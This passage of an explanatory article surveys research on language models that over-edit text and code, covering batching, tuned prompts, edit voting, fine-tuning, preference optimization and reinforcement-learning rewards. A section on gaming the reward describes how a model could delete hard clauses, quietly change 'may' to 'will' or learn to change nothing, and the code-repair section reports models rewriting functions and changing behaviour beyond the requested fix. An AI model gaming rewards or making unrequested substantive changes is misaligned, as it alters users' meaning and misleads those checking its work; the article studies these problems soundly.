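In batches of 120 sentences, Qwen3-8B made about one in nine of the needed edits, and its F0.5 fell to 33.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost recall, but its precision rose from 59 to 65 percent, so its F0.5 barely changed. The three strongest models did best with batches of about 15 sentences, though this raised their F0.5 by only one or two points.

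Karpo and Chernodub propose attention dilution as the explanation. When a language model processes a word, it divides a fixed total of attention among the words in its input. With more sentences in the input, each word gets a smaller share on average, so the model might correct only the most obvious errors and do no polishing. They call this a conjecture and didn't test it. It also doesn't easily explain why Gemini 3 Flash's editing barely changed, or why Claude Sonnet 4.6 made slightly more changes per sentence in large batches. Alternatively, copying several sentences unchanged may make a model more likely to copy the next one.

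The batches consisted of unrelated sentences. A page of prose has a similar number of sentences, roughly 20 to 40, but they depend on one another, and a model may try to smooth the links between them. Pasting in a whole page therefore may not bring the same restraint. For a single sentence, Karpo and Chernodub suggest surrounding it with other faulty sentences and discarding the corrections to those, but they haven't tried this.

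### The best prompt and its limits

Karpo and Chernodub then had Claude Opus 4.6 improve the prompts, with some guidance from a researcher. At each step, Claude examined a model's most common mistakes and proposed one new rule or example. It kept the change only if F0.5 rose on the development sentences and results on the targeted type of error improved. They tested about a hundred candidate prompts for each of four models.

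The prompt tuned for Gemini dropped the 25 types. It lists a few clear errors to fix, such as "He have" for "He has", and some things not to do, such as swapping synonyms, restructuring sentences or adding commas for style. It also tells the model to leave the original unchanged when in doubt. With this prompt and batches of 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.32 on the BEA-2019 test. It had scored about 56.5 with the plain request and 72.9 with the examples and the full list. The best single model trained for the task, from *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, scored 78.70.

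A good prompt can therefore bring a general chat model almost level with a specially trained one on this test. But the test consists mostly of learners' essays in English, and the researchers tuned the prompts on essays from the same collection. Some of the new rules are so specific that they seem to capture the annotators' preferences. One tells the model to split two clauses joined by a comma into separate sentences. On the CoNLL-2014 essays, tuning slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

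A tuned prompt may also suit only the model it was written for. With the Gemini prompt, Qwen3-8B made 7 percent of the needed edits. In the Ukrainian study, a prompt tuned on GPT-4.1-mini cut Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 50 to 38 percent.

The scores are also a poor measure of how the corrected text reads. Karpo and Chernodub used no human judges, and they note that models working in large batches left more awkward phrasing in place.

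### Voting on edits

If a model still makes too many needless changes despite the prompt, a developer might ask a model to review the first attempt. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) reports an experiment in which three older GPT models reworked sentences that another system had deliberately overcorrected. Their instructions warned against both needless changes and missed errors, but overall performance fell.

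Goto and colleagues instead use the differences between several answers from the same model. A missing article has few possible repairs, so a model should make the same one nearly every time, while its attempts at polishing should vary. Their method has four steps:

1. Send the same request eight times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to differ.
2. Compare each answer with the original and extract its edits.
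3. Count how many answers contain each edit.
4. Apply to the original text only the edits whose count reaches a chosen threshold.

In the paper's notation, Eᵢ is the set of edits in answer i, and an edit e is kept if the number of sets containing it is at least the threshold τ. Software copies everything else from the writer's text, so random copying errors almost never end up in the result.

The table applies this to the traffic sentence with invented votes.

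| Edit | Needed? | Votes out of 8 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "accident" to "accidents" | Yes | 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "its" to "it's" | Yes | 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "reduce" to "cut" | No | 7 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| "suggests" to "suggest" | Yes | 6 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| "suggests" to "show" | No | 2 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
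| "may" to "will" | No | 2 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

No threshold produces the minimal version. A threshold of 5 removes both changes to the claim and keeps all three corrections, but it also keeps the unnecessary "cut". A threshold of 7 is worse because it still keeps "cut" and also leaves the faulty verb "suggests" in place. All eight answers corrected the verb, but their votes were split between "suggest" and "show", so neither reached 7. A threshold of 8 removes "cut" but still leaves "suggests".

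A low threshold has a different problem, which is that it can let through edits that conflict. Suppose four answers change "The results suggests" to "The result suggests" and four change it to "The results suggest". With a threshold of 4, the software would apply both edits and write "The result suggest". If the threshold is more than half the number of answers, any two surviving edits must have appeared together in at least one answer, so they are less likely to conflict.

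### What voting gains and what it leaves

Goto and colleagues used separate development sentences to choose the threshold for each model and dataset. The baseline was a single answer at temperature zero, and its prompt already included four worked examples and an instruction to change as few words as possible. The table shows scores on BEA-2019 and on the nearly error-free CWEB-G, before and after voting.

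| Model | Test | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | CWEB-G | 29.4 to 40.8 | 63.9 to 52.1 | 33.0 to 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | CWEB-G | 19.8 to 37.9 | 61.5 to 33.1 | 22.9 to 36.9 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | CWEB-G | 36.0 to 42.0 | 53.5 to 46.8 | 38.5 to 42.9 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | BEA-2019 | 58.4 to 65.0 | 64.4 to 60.3 | 59.5 to 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | BEA-2019 | 52.3 to 66.9 | 61.6 to 51.5 | 54.0 to 63.1 |
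| Qwen3 (8B) | BEA-2019 | 54.8 to 73.8 | 62.9 to 53.7 | 56.3 to 68.7 |

Part of Llama's gain may come from removing irrelevant text rather than from limiting edits. In one published example, its ordinary answer corrects the sentence but then continues with irrelevant text, which voting removes. On CWEB-G, choosing the most typical of the eight answers helped much less than combining their edits, because every answer can contain some needless change.

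Voting also makes the wording of the prompt matter less. Across ten differently worded prompts, voting raised Gemma 2's average F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development sentences from 43.9 to 50.7 and reduced the standard deviation between prompts from 2.6 to 1.2.

The method does little for texts that need many corrections. It lowered F0.5 for two of the three models on JFLEG, where annotators also corrected for fluency, and for all three on German learners' writing. It helped with Czech, which also needed many corrections, so the number of errors can't fully explain these results.

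The main drawback of voting is that the model has to run eight times for every text. In tests with Gemma 2, the gains levelled off at about four answers on BEA-2019 and eight on CWEB-G. A better prompt can reduce the number of runs needed. With Karpo and Chernodub's tuned prompt and batches of five, one run of Qwen3-8B scored 68.8 on the BEA-2019 test, the same as voting over eight runs with the simpler prompt. Tuning that prompt took many trial runs and a collection of corrected sentences, but a developer only has to do it once. Neither study combined a tuned prompt with voting.

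Voting can't remove a change that the model makes every time. If a model makes a needless change in 30 percent of its answers, the chance that at least six of eight answers contain it is about 1 percent. If the model makes the change in 90 percent of its answers, that chance is 96 percent, so the change is slightly more likely with voting than with a single answer.

Voting doesn't remove unwanted edits that a model makes consistently. On CWEB-G, all three models did best with a threshold of 8, which keeps only edits that appear in all eight answers, yet about 60 percent of those edits still didn't match the reference. Some were probably good corrections that the annotators hadn't chosen. Others may resemble a change in one of the paper's examples, where Llama replaced the British spelling "travelling" with "traveling" in at least four of eight answers. To prevent a change like that, the user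 has to name it in the instructions.

### An instruction for correction only

The following request is for a writer who wants only errors fixed. Researchers have tested instructions similar to most of its clauses, but not this exact wording.

> Correct the spelling, grammar and punctuation errors in the text below, and change nothing else. Make the smallest change that fixes each error. Don't replace correct words with synonyms, and don't reorder, join or polish sentences. Keep all numbers, names and quotations, and keep words that limit a claim, such as "may", "some" and "yet". If you aren't sure that something is an error, leave it alone. If a sentence has no errors, copy it exactly. Below the text, mention anything that looks factually wrong, but don't correct it.

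Naming the kinds of error to correct limits what the model may change, while "edit" and "improve" leave that open. A writer who wants only one paragraph corrected should specify the paragraph too, though the model may still go beyond the request. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 improve parts of research abstracts that people had already edited. Telling the models whether to change a word, a phrase or at least a sentence narrowed their edits, but they still made more changes of a sentence or longer than the people had.

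Asking for the smallest change matters when an error has more than one repair, as with "suggest" and "show" in the traffic sentence.

The ban on synonyms and polishing is there because a general request for minimal edits leaves the model to decide what counts as minimal. Specific prohibitions can work very well. In the Ukrainian study, models changed the quotation marks around dialogue to dashes in about 40 of 1,274 sentences, and a single rule against it stopped this. A writer who keeps seeing the same unwanted change can add a rule against it.

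The instructions need a separate clause for numbers and hedges because a model can treat them as matters of style. In *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, Rudkin (2026) argues that words such as "may" and "suggests" can define a claim, so an editor has no authority to remove them to make sentences shorter or more varied.

Telling a model what to preserve doesn't guarantee that it will preserve it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, asked GPT-6 Luna to make research papers more convincing while preserving their numbers, facts and strength of claim. In a pilot, none of 28 whole-paper rewrites passed automatic checks, because the model had altered hedges, claims of novelty, or the distinction between what the researchers had planned and what they had done. When it rewrote single paragraphs, 70.5 percent passed. At that rate, if paragraphs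 failed independently, a ten-paragraph paper would pass about 3 percent of the time. Correcting commas should be much safer than rewriting to persuade, but Yang and Wang didn't test that. They also didn't test rewrites without the instruction to preserve, so their results don't show how much it helped.

Leaving doubtful cases alone protects deliberate oddities and technical terms but misses some errors. The Gemini prompt has a similar rule, and *CLFEC* (2026), in a prompt for proofreading professional Chinese, tells the model not to correct an error it can't confidently identify.

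Telling the model to copy correct sentences makes clear that it doesn't have to find something to fix. Even Karpo and Chernodub's plain request included this instruction, so their comparison doesn't show how much it contributes.

The final clause is an instruction to raise queries, like the one about the wrong percentage in the traffic note. Developers should leave the clause out if their software publishes the answer automatically.

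## Training models to correct text without rewriting it

Prompts and voting don't change the model itself, so it still tends to reword text whenever the instructions are weaker. Developers can try to remove this tendency by training the model on different examples or with a reward for small corrections. They can also train it to output only its edits and have software copy the rest of the writer's text.

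### Models that output only the edits

Sequence taggers, which label each word as one to keep, delete or replace, are the oldest of these methods still in common use. According to Bryant and colleagues, taggers run five to ten times faster than systems that write out the whole sentence. But most labels apply to a single word, so a tagger sometimes can't make a fluency edit that spans several. Someone also has to define the labels, which is harder in languages whose words take many forms. In *Enhancing Text Editing for Grammatical Error Correction*, Alhafni and Habash avoid this for Arabic by deriving the labels from corrected text.

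Language models can be trained to work in a similar way. Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Reducing Sequence Length by Predicting Edit Spans with Large Language Models*, number the gaps between words, starting with 0 before the first word. The model gives the start and end of each passage to replace, followed by the new words. For the traffic sentence, counting the comma as a word, the minimal correction would be:

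> 2 3 suggest, 9 10 accidents, 19 20 it's

An edit with the same start and end is an insertion, and one with no new words is a deletion. A model that finds nothing to correct writes "None". Software applies the edits from last to first, so that one edit doesn't shift the position of the next, and ignores any that fall outside the text.

With this format, a model can't change a word by miscopying it. The format doesn't limit how much a model can reword, though, because a single edit can replace a whole sentence. Kaneko and Okazaki trained the same models to paraphrase questions in this format, and the models did about as well as those that wrote out the full text.

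The format made little difference to correction scores. On the CoNLL-2014 essays, LLaMA's score rose from 68.2 to 69.1, while BLOOM's fell from 66.4 to 65.8. Kaneko and Okazaki don't report precision separately, so these scores don't show whether the models made fewer needless edits. They were more concerned that a model trained to write out mostly unchanged text may learn to copy the errors too. The main gain was speed, since the output for grammar correction was as short as 21 percent of the full text.

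A model that miscounts can also replace the wrong word, and the software will detect the error only if the position is outside the text. Training only on editing tasks also weakens a model's other abilities. Scores on general questions fell by 7 to 9 points for models that output edits and by 4 to 6 points for models that wrote full text.

### Error-free examples

Training can also teach a model to make only the necessary corrections while still writing out the whole text. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, by Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, does this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, by choosing which sentences the model sees and in what order.

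A model trained only on sentences with errors learns to always change something. Training data can also include sentences without errors, for which the correct output is an exact copy of the input. Many of these sentences are slightly awkward, so training on them makes the model more likely to keep wording that it would otherwise polish.

Staruch and colleagues trained Gemma 2 in three steps:

1. They started with about 28,000 sentences from learners' exam answers. In the best version, they also paired each corrected sentence with itself, as an extra example that needed no change.
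2. They continued with only the sentences from the BEA-2019 training essays that contained errors.
3. They finished with only the error-free sentences from those essays, at a much lower learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model.

The last step trains the model only to copy, so too much of it would produce a model that never corrects anything. The table shows how the final learning rate affected the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The last column, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of the model's edits that didn't match the reference for every 100 edits in the reference.

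| Final learning rate | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Unmatched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 31 |
| 0.0000002 | 69.2 | 56.4 | 66.2 | 25 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.5 | 50.1 | 67.2 | 18 |
| 0.0000004 | 76.7 | 43.5 | 66.6 | 13 |
| 0.0000005 | 78.9 | 31.8 | 60.9 | 9 |

Raising the rate from the lowest setting to the middle one removed 13 unmatched edits but also lost 8 good ones, and raising it to the highest removed only about 9 more unmatched edits while losing another 18 good ones. The best setting is therefore easy to miss, and Staruch and colleagues warn that developers would need to search for it again with any other model or dataset.

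Much of the benefit comes from including error-free sentences at all, rather than from leaving them until last. On the development sentences, the best schedule scored 67.2, while mixing all the error-free pairs with the others scored 66.9. The schedule scored much higher on the BEA-2019 test (77.4 against 74.1) but slightly lower on CoNLL-2014 (69.2 against 69.4).

The score of 78.70 on BEA-2019 came from a larger Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, trained on the same schedule. Its precision was 82.3 and its recall 67.0. It scored lower than the smaller model on CoNLL-2014, and Staruch and colleagues suspect that the learning rate, which was chosen for the smaller model, made the larger one too cautious.

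The same comparison includes GECToR, a much smaller tagger with 355 million parameters. Its precision on BEA-2019 was 80.7, slightly above the smaller Gemma 2's 79.9, but it made far fewer of the needed corrections, with a recall of 53 against 69.

A model trained on answers that contain uncorrected errors can learn to leave some errors alone. Staruch and colleagues set aside the training sentences that a Llama model had altered, most of which contained errors that annotators had missed. Adding these sentences back in their original form slightly lowered recall in all three models they tried, while adding them with Llama's changes slightly raised it.

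### Giving edits more weight than copied words

Supervised examples show a model a good correction but not a bad one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model also gets a rejected answer. For a request x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π₀, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

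The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Every term counts equally, which is a problem when the two answers are nearly the same. Suppose the minimal version of the traffic sentence is preferred to the overstepping one. Both versions start with the same two words, whose terms cancel. Of the minimal version's other 21 words, 17 also appear in the overstepping version, but their terms don't cancel exactly because different words come before them. Training can therefore reduce the loss partly by adjusting the probabilities of ordinary words such as "cities", even though the comparison was meant to be about "show" and "will".

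Edit-wise preference optimization (EPO), which Liang, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives more weight to the tokens inside edits. In simplified form, each answer's log ratio becomes

Σ wₜ log [π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)]

where yₜ is the token at position t, given everything before it, and the weight wₜ is larger if that token belongs to an edit. In the overstepping version, "show", "will" and "many" would get the larger weight. A deletion is harder to handle this way, since the missing "yet" leaves no token to weight.

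Staruch and colleagues list results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with EPO, which scored 70.26 on CoNLL-2014, the highest of the single models they compared, and 75.91 on BEA-2019. Their own 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored about a point lower on CoNLL-2014 and 1.5 points higher on BEA-2019. The two started from different base models, so we can't tell from these scores which method better prevents needless edits. A developer could use both by including error-free sentences among the preference pairs.

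EPO makes the comparison more precise, but someone still has to decide which answer is better. If the preferred answers contain polished wording, the extra weight will train the model to polish.

### Making a specified edit in a longer text

Sometimes the user knows exactly what to change, such as a name in one paragraph, and the model should leave everything else alone. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, built InstrEditBench, a collection of more than 30,000 such tasks, and trained small models called FineEdit on it. The texts are Wikipedia passages, scientific documents in the LaTeX typesetting language, program code and database commands.

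A language model wrote the edit requests and a model carried them out. Zeng and colleagues then used a program to list every difference between the original and edited texts. Another model compared that list with the request and scored the edit. The researchers kept only edits that scored at least 9. When people checked samples of the accepted edits, 94 percent were correct if the filtering had used the list, compared with 85 percent if it hadn't. A cutoff of 8 let in edits that followed the request but also added extra spaces throughout the paragraph.

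FineEdit is trained on these examples by supervised fine-tuning, with no separate penalty for extra changes. It learns to avoid them because filtering leaves examples in which almost all the text outside the requested edit is unchanged.

The table shows how closely the models' output matched the reference edits. The measure is BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words and runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | All texts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, several edits in turn |
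|---|---|---|---|
| FineEdit-Pro | 0.925 | 0.852 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.829 | 0.763 | 0.779 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.585 | 0.913 | 0.862 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, two examples | 0.801 | 0.938 | 0.927 |

FineEdit-Pro was best overall, but only because of the code, database and LaTeX tasks. On Wikipedia prose, it did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash, a now-old general model with no special training. BLEU is also a poor measure of small edits. If a request asks for one phrase to be changed in a long passage, the unedited passage would score close to 1, and Zeng and colleagues don't report that score for comparison.

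In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the request was to replace "Falcon" with "Captain America" in a sentence about a film character who was "formerly the Falcon". FineEdit-Pro wrote "formerly the Captain America", which they mark as correct. The edit followed the request but made the sentence false, and a copy editor would have queried it.

### Rewards for small corrections

Most recent studies that apply reinforcement learning to text correction use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several corrections of the same sentence, a program scores them, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

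Li and colleagues used a simple set of rewards for correcting Chinese:

| Original sentence | What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Left it alone | 6 |
| Correct | Changed it | −0.1 |
| Faulty | Corrected it | 2.1 |
| Faulty | Changed it, but it was still wrong | 0.1 |
| Faulty | Left it alone | −0.05 |

(Their formula has 4 in the top row, but they write that they tried both and chose 6 because it gave a higher F0.5.)

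The reward for leaving correct sentences alone is large, but its size probably hardly matters, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers leave a correct sentence alone and two change it. The adjusted scores are 0.58 and −1.73 whether the reward is 6 or 4. Apart from a small extra reward for correct formatting, only the order of the rewards matters here, so the number of error-free sentences in the training data is likely to have more influence than the size of the reward for each.

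The rewards also favor editing a faulty sentence over leaving it alone, because a failed correction earns slightly more than no correction. Li and colleagues report the best results to date on one Chinese test, with a notable increase in recall, but this shows that the model found more errors, not that it made fewer needless changes. They avoided the usual English tests partly because models that rewrite for fluency score poorly on them, even though such rewriting is the problem at issue here.

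A finer reward comes from Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *CSRP*, again for Chinese. It depends on three distances: from the original to the reference, from the model's answer to the reference, and from the original to the model's answer. If these are d(S,G), d(P,G) and d(S,P), then

improvement = [d(S,G) − d(P,G)] / d(S,G)

efficiency = [d(S,G) − d(P,G)] / d(S,P)

Improvement is the fraction of the original distance to the reference that the model has removed. Efficiency compares this progress with the amount of editing it took. An answer that matches the reference scores 10, one that only gets closer scores 2 + 5 × improvement × efficiency, and one that gets no closer scores −3. The table applies these rules to the traffic sentence, with distances counted in words and the minimal version as the reference.

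| Answer | Improvement | Efficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal version | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Only "accidents" and "it's" corrected | 0.67 | 1 | 5.3 |
| All three errors corrected, "reduce" changed to "cut" | 0.67 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| All three errors corrected, "may" changed to "will" | 0.67 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Overstepping version | −0.33 | −0.17 | −3 |

This reward discourages a model from using unneeded words and gives it no advantage for doing nothing. But the reward penalizes the harmless "cut" and the substantive "will" equally.

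Tian and colleagues write that when a sentence is already correct, an exact copy gets a reward of 2 and any change gets a penalty of 2. Their printed formula would instead give −3 in both cases, so it would not favor leaving a correct sentence alone.

On their main test, the training raised precision from 48.7 to 57.2, while recall barely changed, from 35.8 to 35.6. For every 100 edits in the reference, the model made about 27 edits that didn't match it, down from 38. Part of the gain came from extra data, since supervised training on the same additional sentences raised precision to 52.2. The other five points are good evidence that the reward helped. But about 96 percent of the test's sentences contain errors, according to Li and colleagues' figures, so it barely tests whether a model leaves correct text alone.

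Tian and colleagues also had the model explain each error before correcting it. This raised precision from 44.9 to 48.7 before any reinforcement learning, whereas asking GPT-4 for a critique in the Wikipedia study led to more needless edits. The explanations probably helped because a larger model, which had been given the right corrections, wrote the example explanations. Tian and colleagues didn't let the larger model choose the corrections itself, because it overcorrected badly when they did.

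### How a model can game the reward

None of these rewards measures meaning directly. A developer who wanted to include it might try

reward = a × (share of errors corrected) + b × (meaning preserved) − c × (words changed)

The weights are hard to set because an unchanged text gets the full score for meaning and no penalty for size. Suppose a and b are 1 and c is 0.4. The unchanged traffic sentence scores 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, while the minimal version scores 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8, so training would teach the model to change nothing. Penalizing only changes beyond the necessary three would be better, but then someone has to supply a reference or judge which changes were necessary.

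Each term also has its own loophole:

- If a grammar checker counts the errors that remain, the model can delete a difficult clause instead of correcting it. If a reference decides, the model learns the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.
- If embeddings measure meaning, changing "may" to "will" costs almost nothing. Reinforcement learning makes this worse than it is in ordinary testing, because any change that raises the other terms without lowering the meaning score becomes more frequent. A strict comparison with the original has the opposite problem, since it would penalize correcting "pubic meeting".
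- If edit distance measures size, replacing "may" is cheap but moving a misplaced phrase is expensive, so the model has a reason to avoid some good corrections.

A reward designed to prevent failures can still favor a bad edit. Tian and colleagues give a reward of −2 for an empty answer. Under their printed values, a model that can't improve a faulty sentence would be penalized less for deleting it than for leaving it alone. Their training also keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, which probably prevents such deletions.

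One way to close some of the loopholes is to stop adding the reward terms together. If changing any claim reduces the reward to zero, the model can't make up for a lost "not" with better grammar. This requires a reliable check of each edit. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues built an automated judge that rates single edits for grammar, faithfulness and fluency, and one version agreed with human annotators 90 percent of the time. The judge can recognize good corrections that are missing from the reference. But changing "reduce" to "cut" could pass on all three counts, so a reward for minimal editing would also have to depend on whether there was an error to correct.

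Some researchers train models without reference corrections. *VAA-CSEC* (2026) describes CEC-Zero, which groups a model's candidate corrections by similarity and rewards agreement among them. Like voting, this can't remove a needless change that the model makes every time, and rewarding that agreement would reinforce the change.

### Learning from the edits that writers accept

A writer's decisions about each edit might show what they meant, which references and judges can't do. Suppose the traffic writer sees the overstepping version as tracked changes, accepts "accidents" and "it's", corrects "show" to "suggest", and rejects the rest. The writer's final text and the model's draft then form a preference pair, with the final text preferred, and they differ only where the writer objected.

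*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways to learn from people's edits to a model's drafts. A developer can train the model to imitate the final text, to prefer the final text to the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing, as measured by edit distance. Imitation works badly if people fix only part of what is wrong, because the final text is then still a poor example. Preference training assumes only that the final text is better than the draft.

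Because the best method depends on the users and the data, Misra and colleagues train several models and track how much editing each model's drafts need. The system increasingly chooses the model whose drafts need the least, while still trying the others occasionally. This did better than any single method across a range of tests. But the users were simulated, and the models were writing new text rather than correcting text a user had written.

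In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model on real edits, using professional-style corrections of machine translations as preference pairs. The model moved towards the corrected style, and the best results came from training it first to imitate the corrections and then to prefer them. Unlike a translation, which can be checked against its source text, a draft may be the only record of what its writer meant.

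All these methods treat an unedited passage as approved, but people often leave in things they wouldn't have written. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They made so many fewer and smaller edits than expected that the researchers changed their planned analysis. Some of the paragraphs may have been accurate already, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) gives other reasons for accepting a model's words. Some participants treated its suggestions as the default, and others accepted them because the prose was better than their own. Participants did reject suggestions that didn't reflect their voice or experience.

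Rejections are therefore probably better evidence than acceptances of what a writer wants. A developer could give rejections more weight, or count an acceptance only if the writer had looked at that particular change.

Acceptance can also depend on who proposed the edit. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) examined edits that users of a programming forum proposed to other people's posts. About one in six edits were rejected. Accepted and rejected edits differed more in the proposer's record than in any measured feature of the text. People whose edits were accepted had an average of 52 earlier acceptances, compared with 29 for people whose edits were rejected, while changes in readability made almost no difference. Experienced editors may propose better edits, but reviewers may also trust them more. If writers come to trust an assistant in the same way, they may accept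 more of its edits even if the edits don't improve.

None of these studies shows that a training method preserves a writer's voice or intent during correction. The correction studies measure agreement with reference corrections, FineEdit's scores measure agreement with a model's edits, and Misra and colleagues rely on simulated preferences. Making fewer needless edits should leave more of the writer's wording in place, which may help preserve voice. The effect on intent is less certain, because a model that makes 18 unmatched edits instead of 31 may still make the ones that change a claim.

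A direct test would have writers submit their own drafts to versions of a model from before and after the training, without knowing which version made the corrections. They would mark whether each change was needed, whether it kept their meaning, and whether they would have written it that way. Including a few edits that obviously change the meaning would show how carefully the writers were reading.

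## What code repair shows about small edits

Studies of prose correction depend on somebody's opinion of which words needed changing. Studies of code repair mostly avoid this problem. Researchers can break a working program on purpose and ask a model to fix it. Undoing the damage is then a correct fix, and usually the smallest one. Researchers can also check a fix automatically with tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

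Suppose a function (a piece of a program that does one job) lists the cities with fewer than 30 accidents, and a researcher changes `n < 30` to `n <= 30`. The list now wrongly includes cities with exactly 30 accidents, so a test that includes such a city fails. Changing the comparison back repairs the function. A model that makes this fix but also renames the variables and adds a check for missing data has over-edited, even though the test passes.

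### Bugs planted in 400 functions

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, built 400 repair tasks from the solutions in BigCodeBench, a public set of Python problems with tests. They used software to plant one or two bugs in each solution, such as a swapped comparison sign, a count that stops one too early or a reversed sort order, and kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the fixes change a single token, which in code is a name, number or symbol, and none affects more than two lines.

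Their main measure is the excess edit distance:

excess = d(output, buggy) − d(reference, buggy)

Here d is the edit distance between two versions of a function, counted in tokens and divided by the length of the longer version. Comments and layout don't count. The reference is the function with the planted bugs undone. Suppose a buggy function has 50 tokens and the right fix replaces one of them. If a model replaces that token and nine others, its excess is 10/50 − 1/50, or 0.18. The averages include only fixes that pass the tests, so a model can't get a good score by leaving the bug in place.

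To check the measure, three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of working fixes without knowing which models had written them. When a majority judged one fix easier to review, that fix had the lower excess 95 percent of the time. For faithfulness to the original, the figure was 97 percent. In a separate check of 100 working fixes with a high excess, one annotator found unnecessary changes in 79, judged 17 to be reasonable alternatives, and couldn't decide about the other four. A high excess is therefore good evidence of over-editing, but it doesn't prove that a particular fix was over-edited.

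### One wrong line and 60 new ones

Zhu and colleagues tested 20 models, five times each, on a function in which a limit was off by one. Changing a single line fixes it, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which check the inputs, convert data types, hide missing values and resample a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug didn't require a rewrite.

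They compared two requests on the full set of tasks, differing only at the end. The plain request ended with "Fix and complete my function." The other added a preservation instruction, "but keep as much of the original code as possible." The table shows how many functions passed their tests and the average excess, with reasoning turned off in every row except the last, which averages all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

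| Model | Passed, plain | Excess, plain | Passed, preserving | Excess, preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |
| All 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

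The instruction lowered the excess in every setting and raised the pass rate in 40 of them. The average gain of 2.3 points is small, but it means that the restraint did not lower the pass rate on average. A model that rewrites a whole function has more chances to break it, which may explain the gain.

Stricter wording reduced the excess further. With the small model Qwen3-14B, a limit of three changed lines cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.024, while the pass rate stayed at 79 percent. That limit suits these tasks, where no fix needs more than two lines, but it would rule out many ordinary repairs.

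### Reasoning, size and the kinds of unneeded change

Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's average excess from 0.327 to 0.395 with the plain request, but lowered it from 0.285 to 0.226 with the preservation instruction. This may be because reasoning helps a model do more of whatever it takes the job to be. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek V3.2, which did slightly worse with reasoning even when told to preserve the code.

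Larger models didn't reliably make fewer unnecessary changes either. In a family of Qwen coding models, pass rates generally rose with size, but the excess also rose, from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Difficulty doesn't explain over-editing well. Some planted bugs made a function take a slice of a list that started or ended one item off. Models fixed 87 percent of these, a higher share than for the other bugs that provoked large rewrites, yet the fixes had the highest average excess, at 0.353. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can treat a small slip of this kind as a sign that the rest of the function is unreliable.

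They also had GPT-5.5 sort 530 working fixes with an excess of at least 0.5. A fix could belong to several categories.

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Handling several input formats that nobody had mentioned |
| Solving the task again in a different way | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count with new dictionaries and loops |
| Changed behavior | 34.7% | Saving one combined list instead of one record per line |
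| Added features | 23.6% | Adding average lines, a legend and a grid to a chart |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | Adding a built-in list of common words |

Changed behavior is the closest equivalent to a substantive change in prose. Another program that reads the saved file line by line could stop working, even though the function passes its own tests. The share of fixes that change behavior is uncertain, because five models that labeled a sample agreed only moderately about this category (kappa of 0.40).

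### Training a model to make small fixes

Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with planted bugs. They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning on the reference fixes.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own smallest working fixes.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), with the model's smallest working fix preferred to its largest.
- Reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each program and a reward for each attempt.

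The reward was

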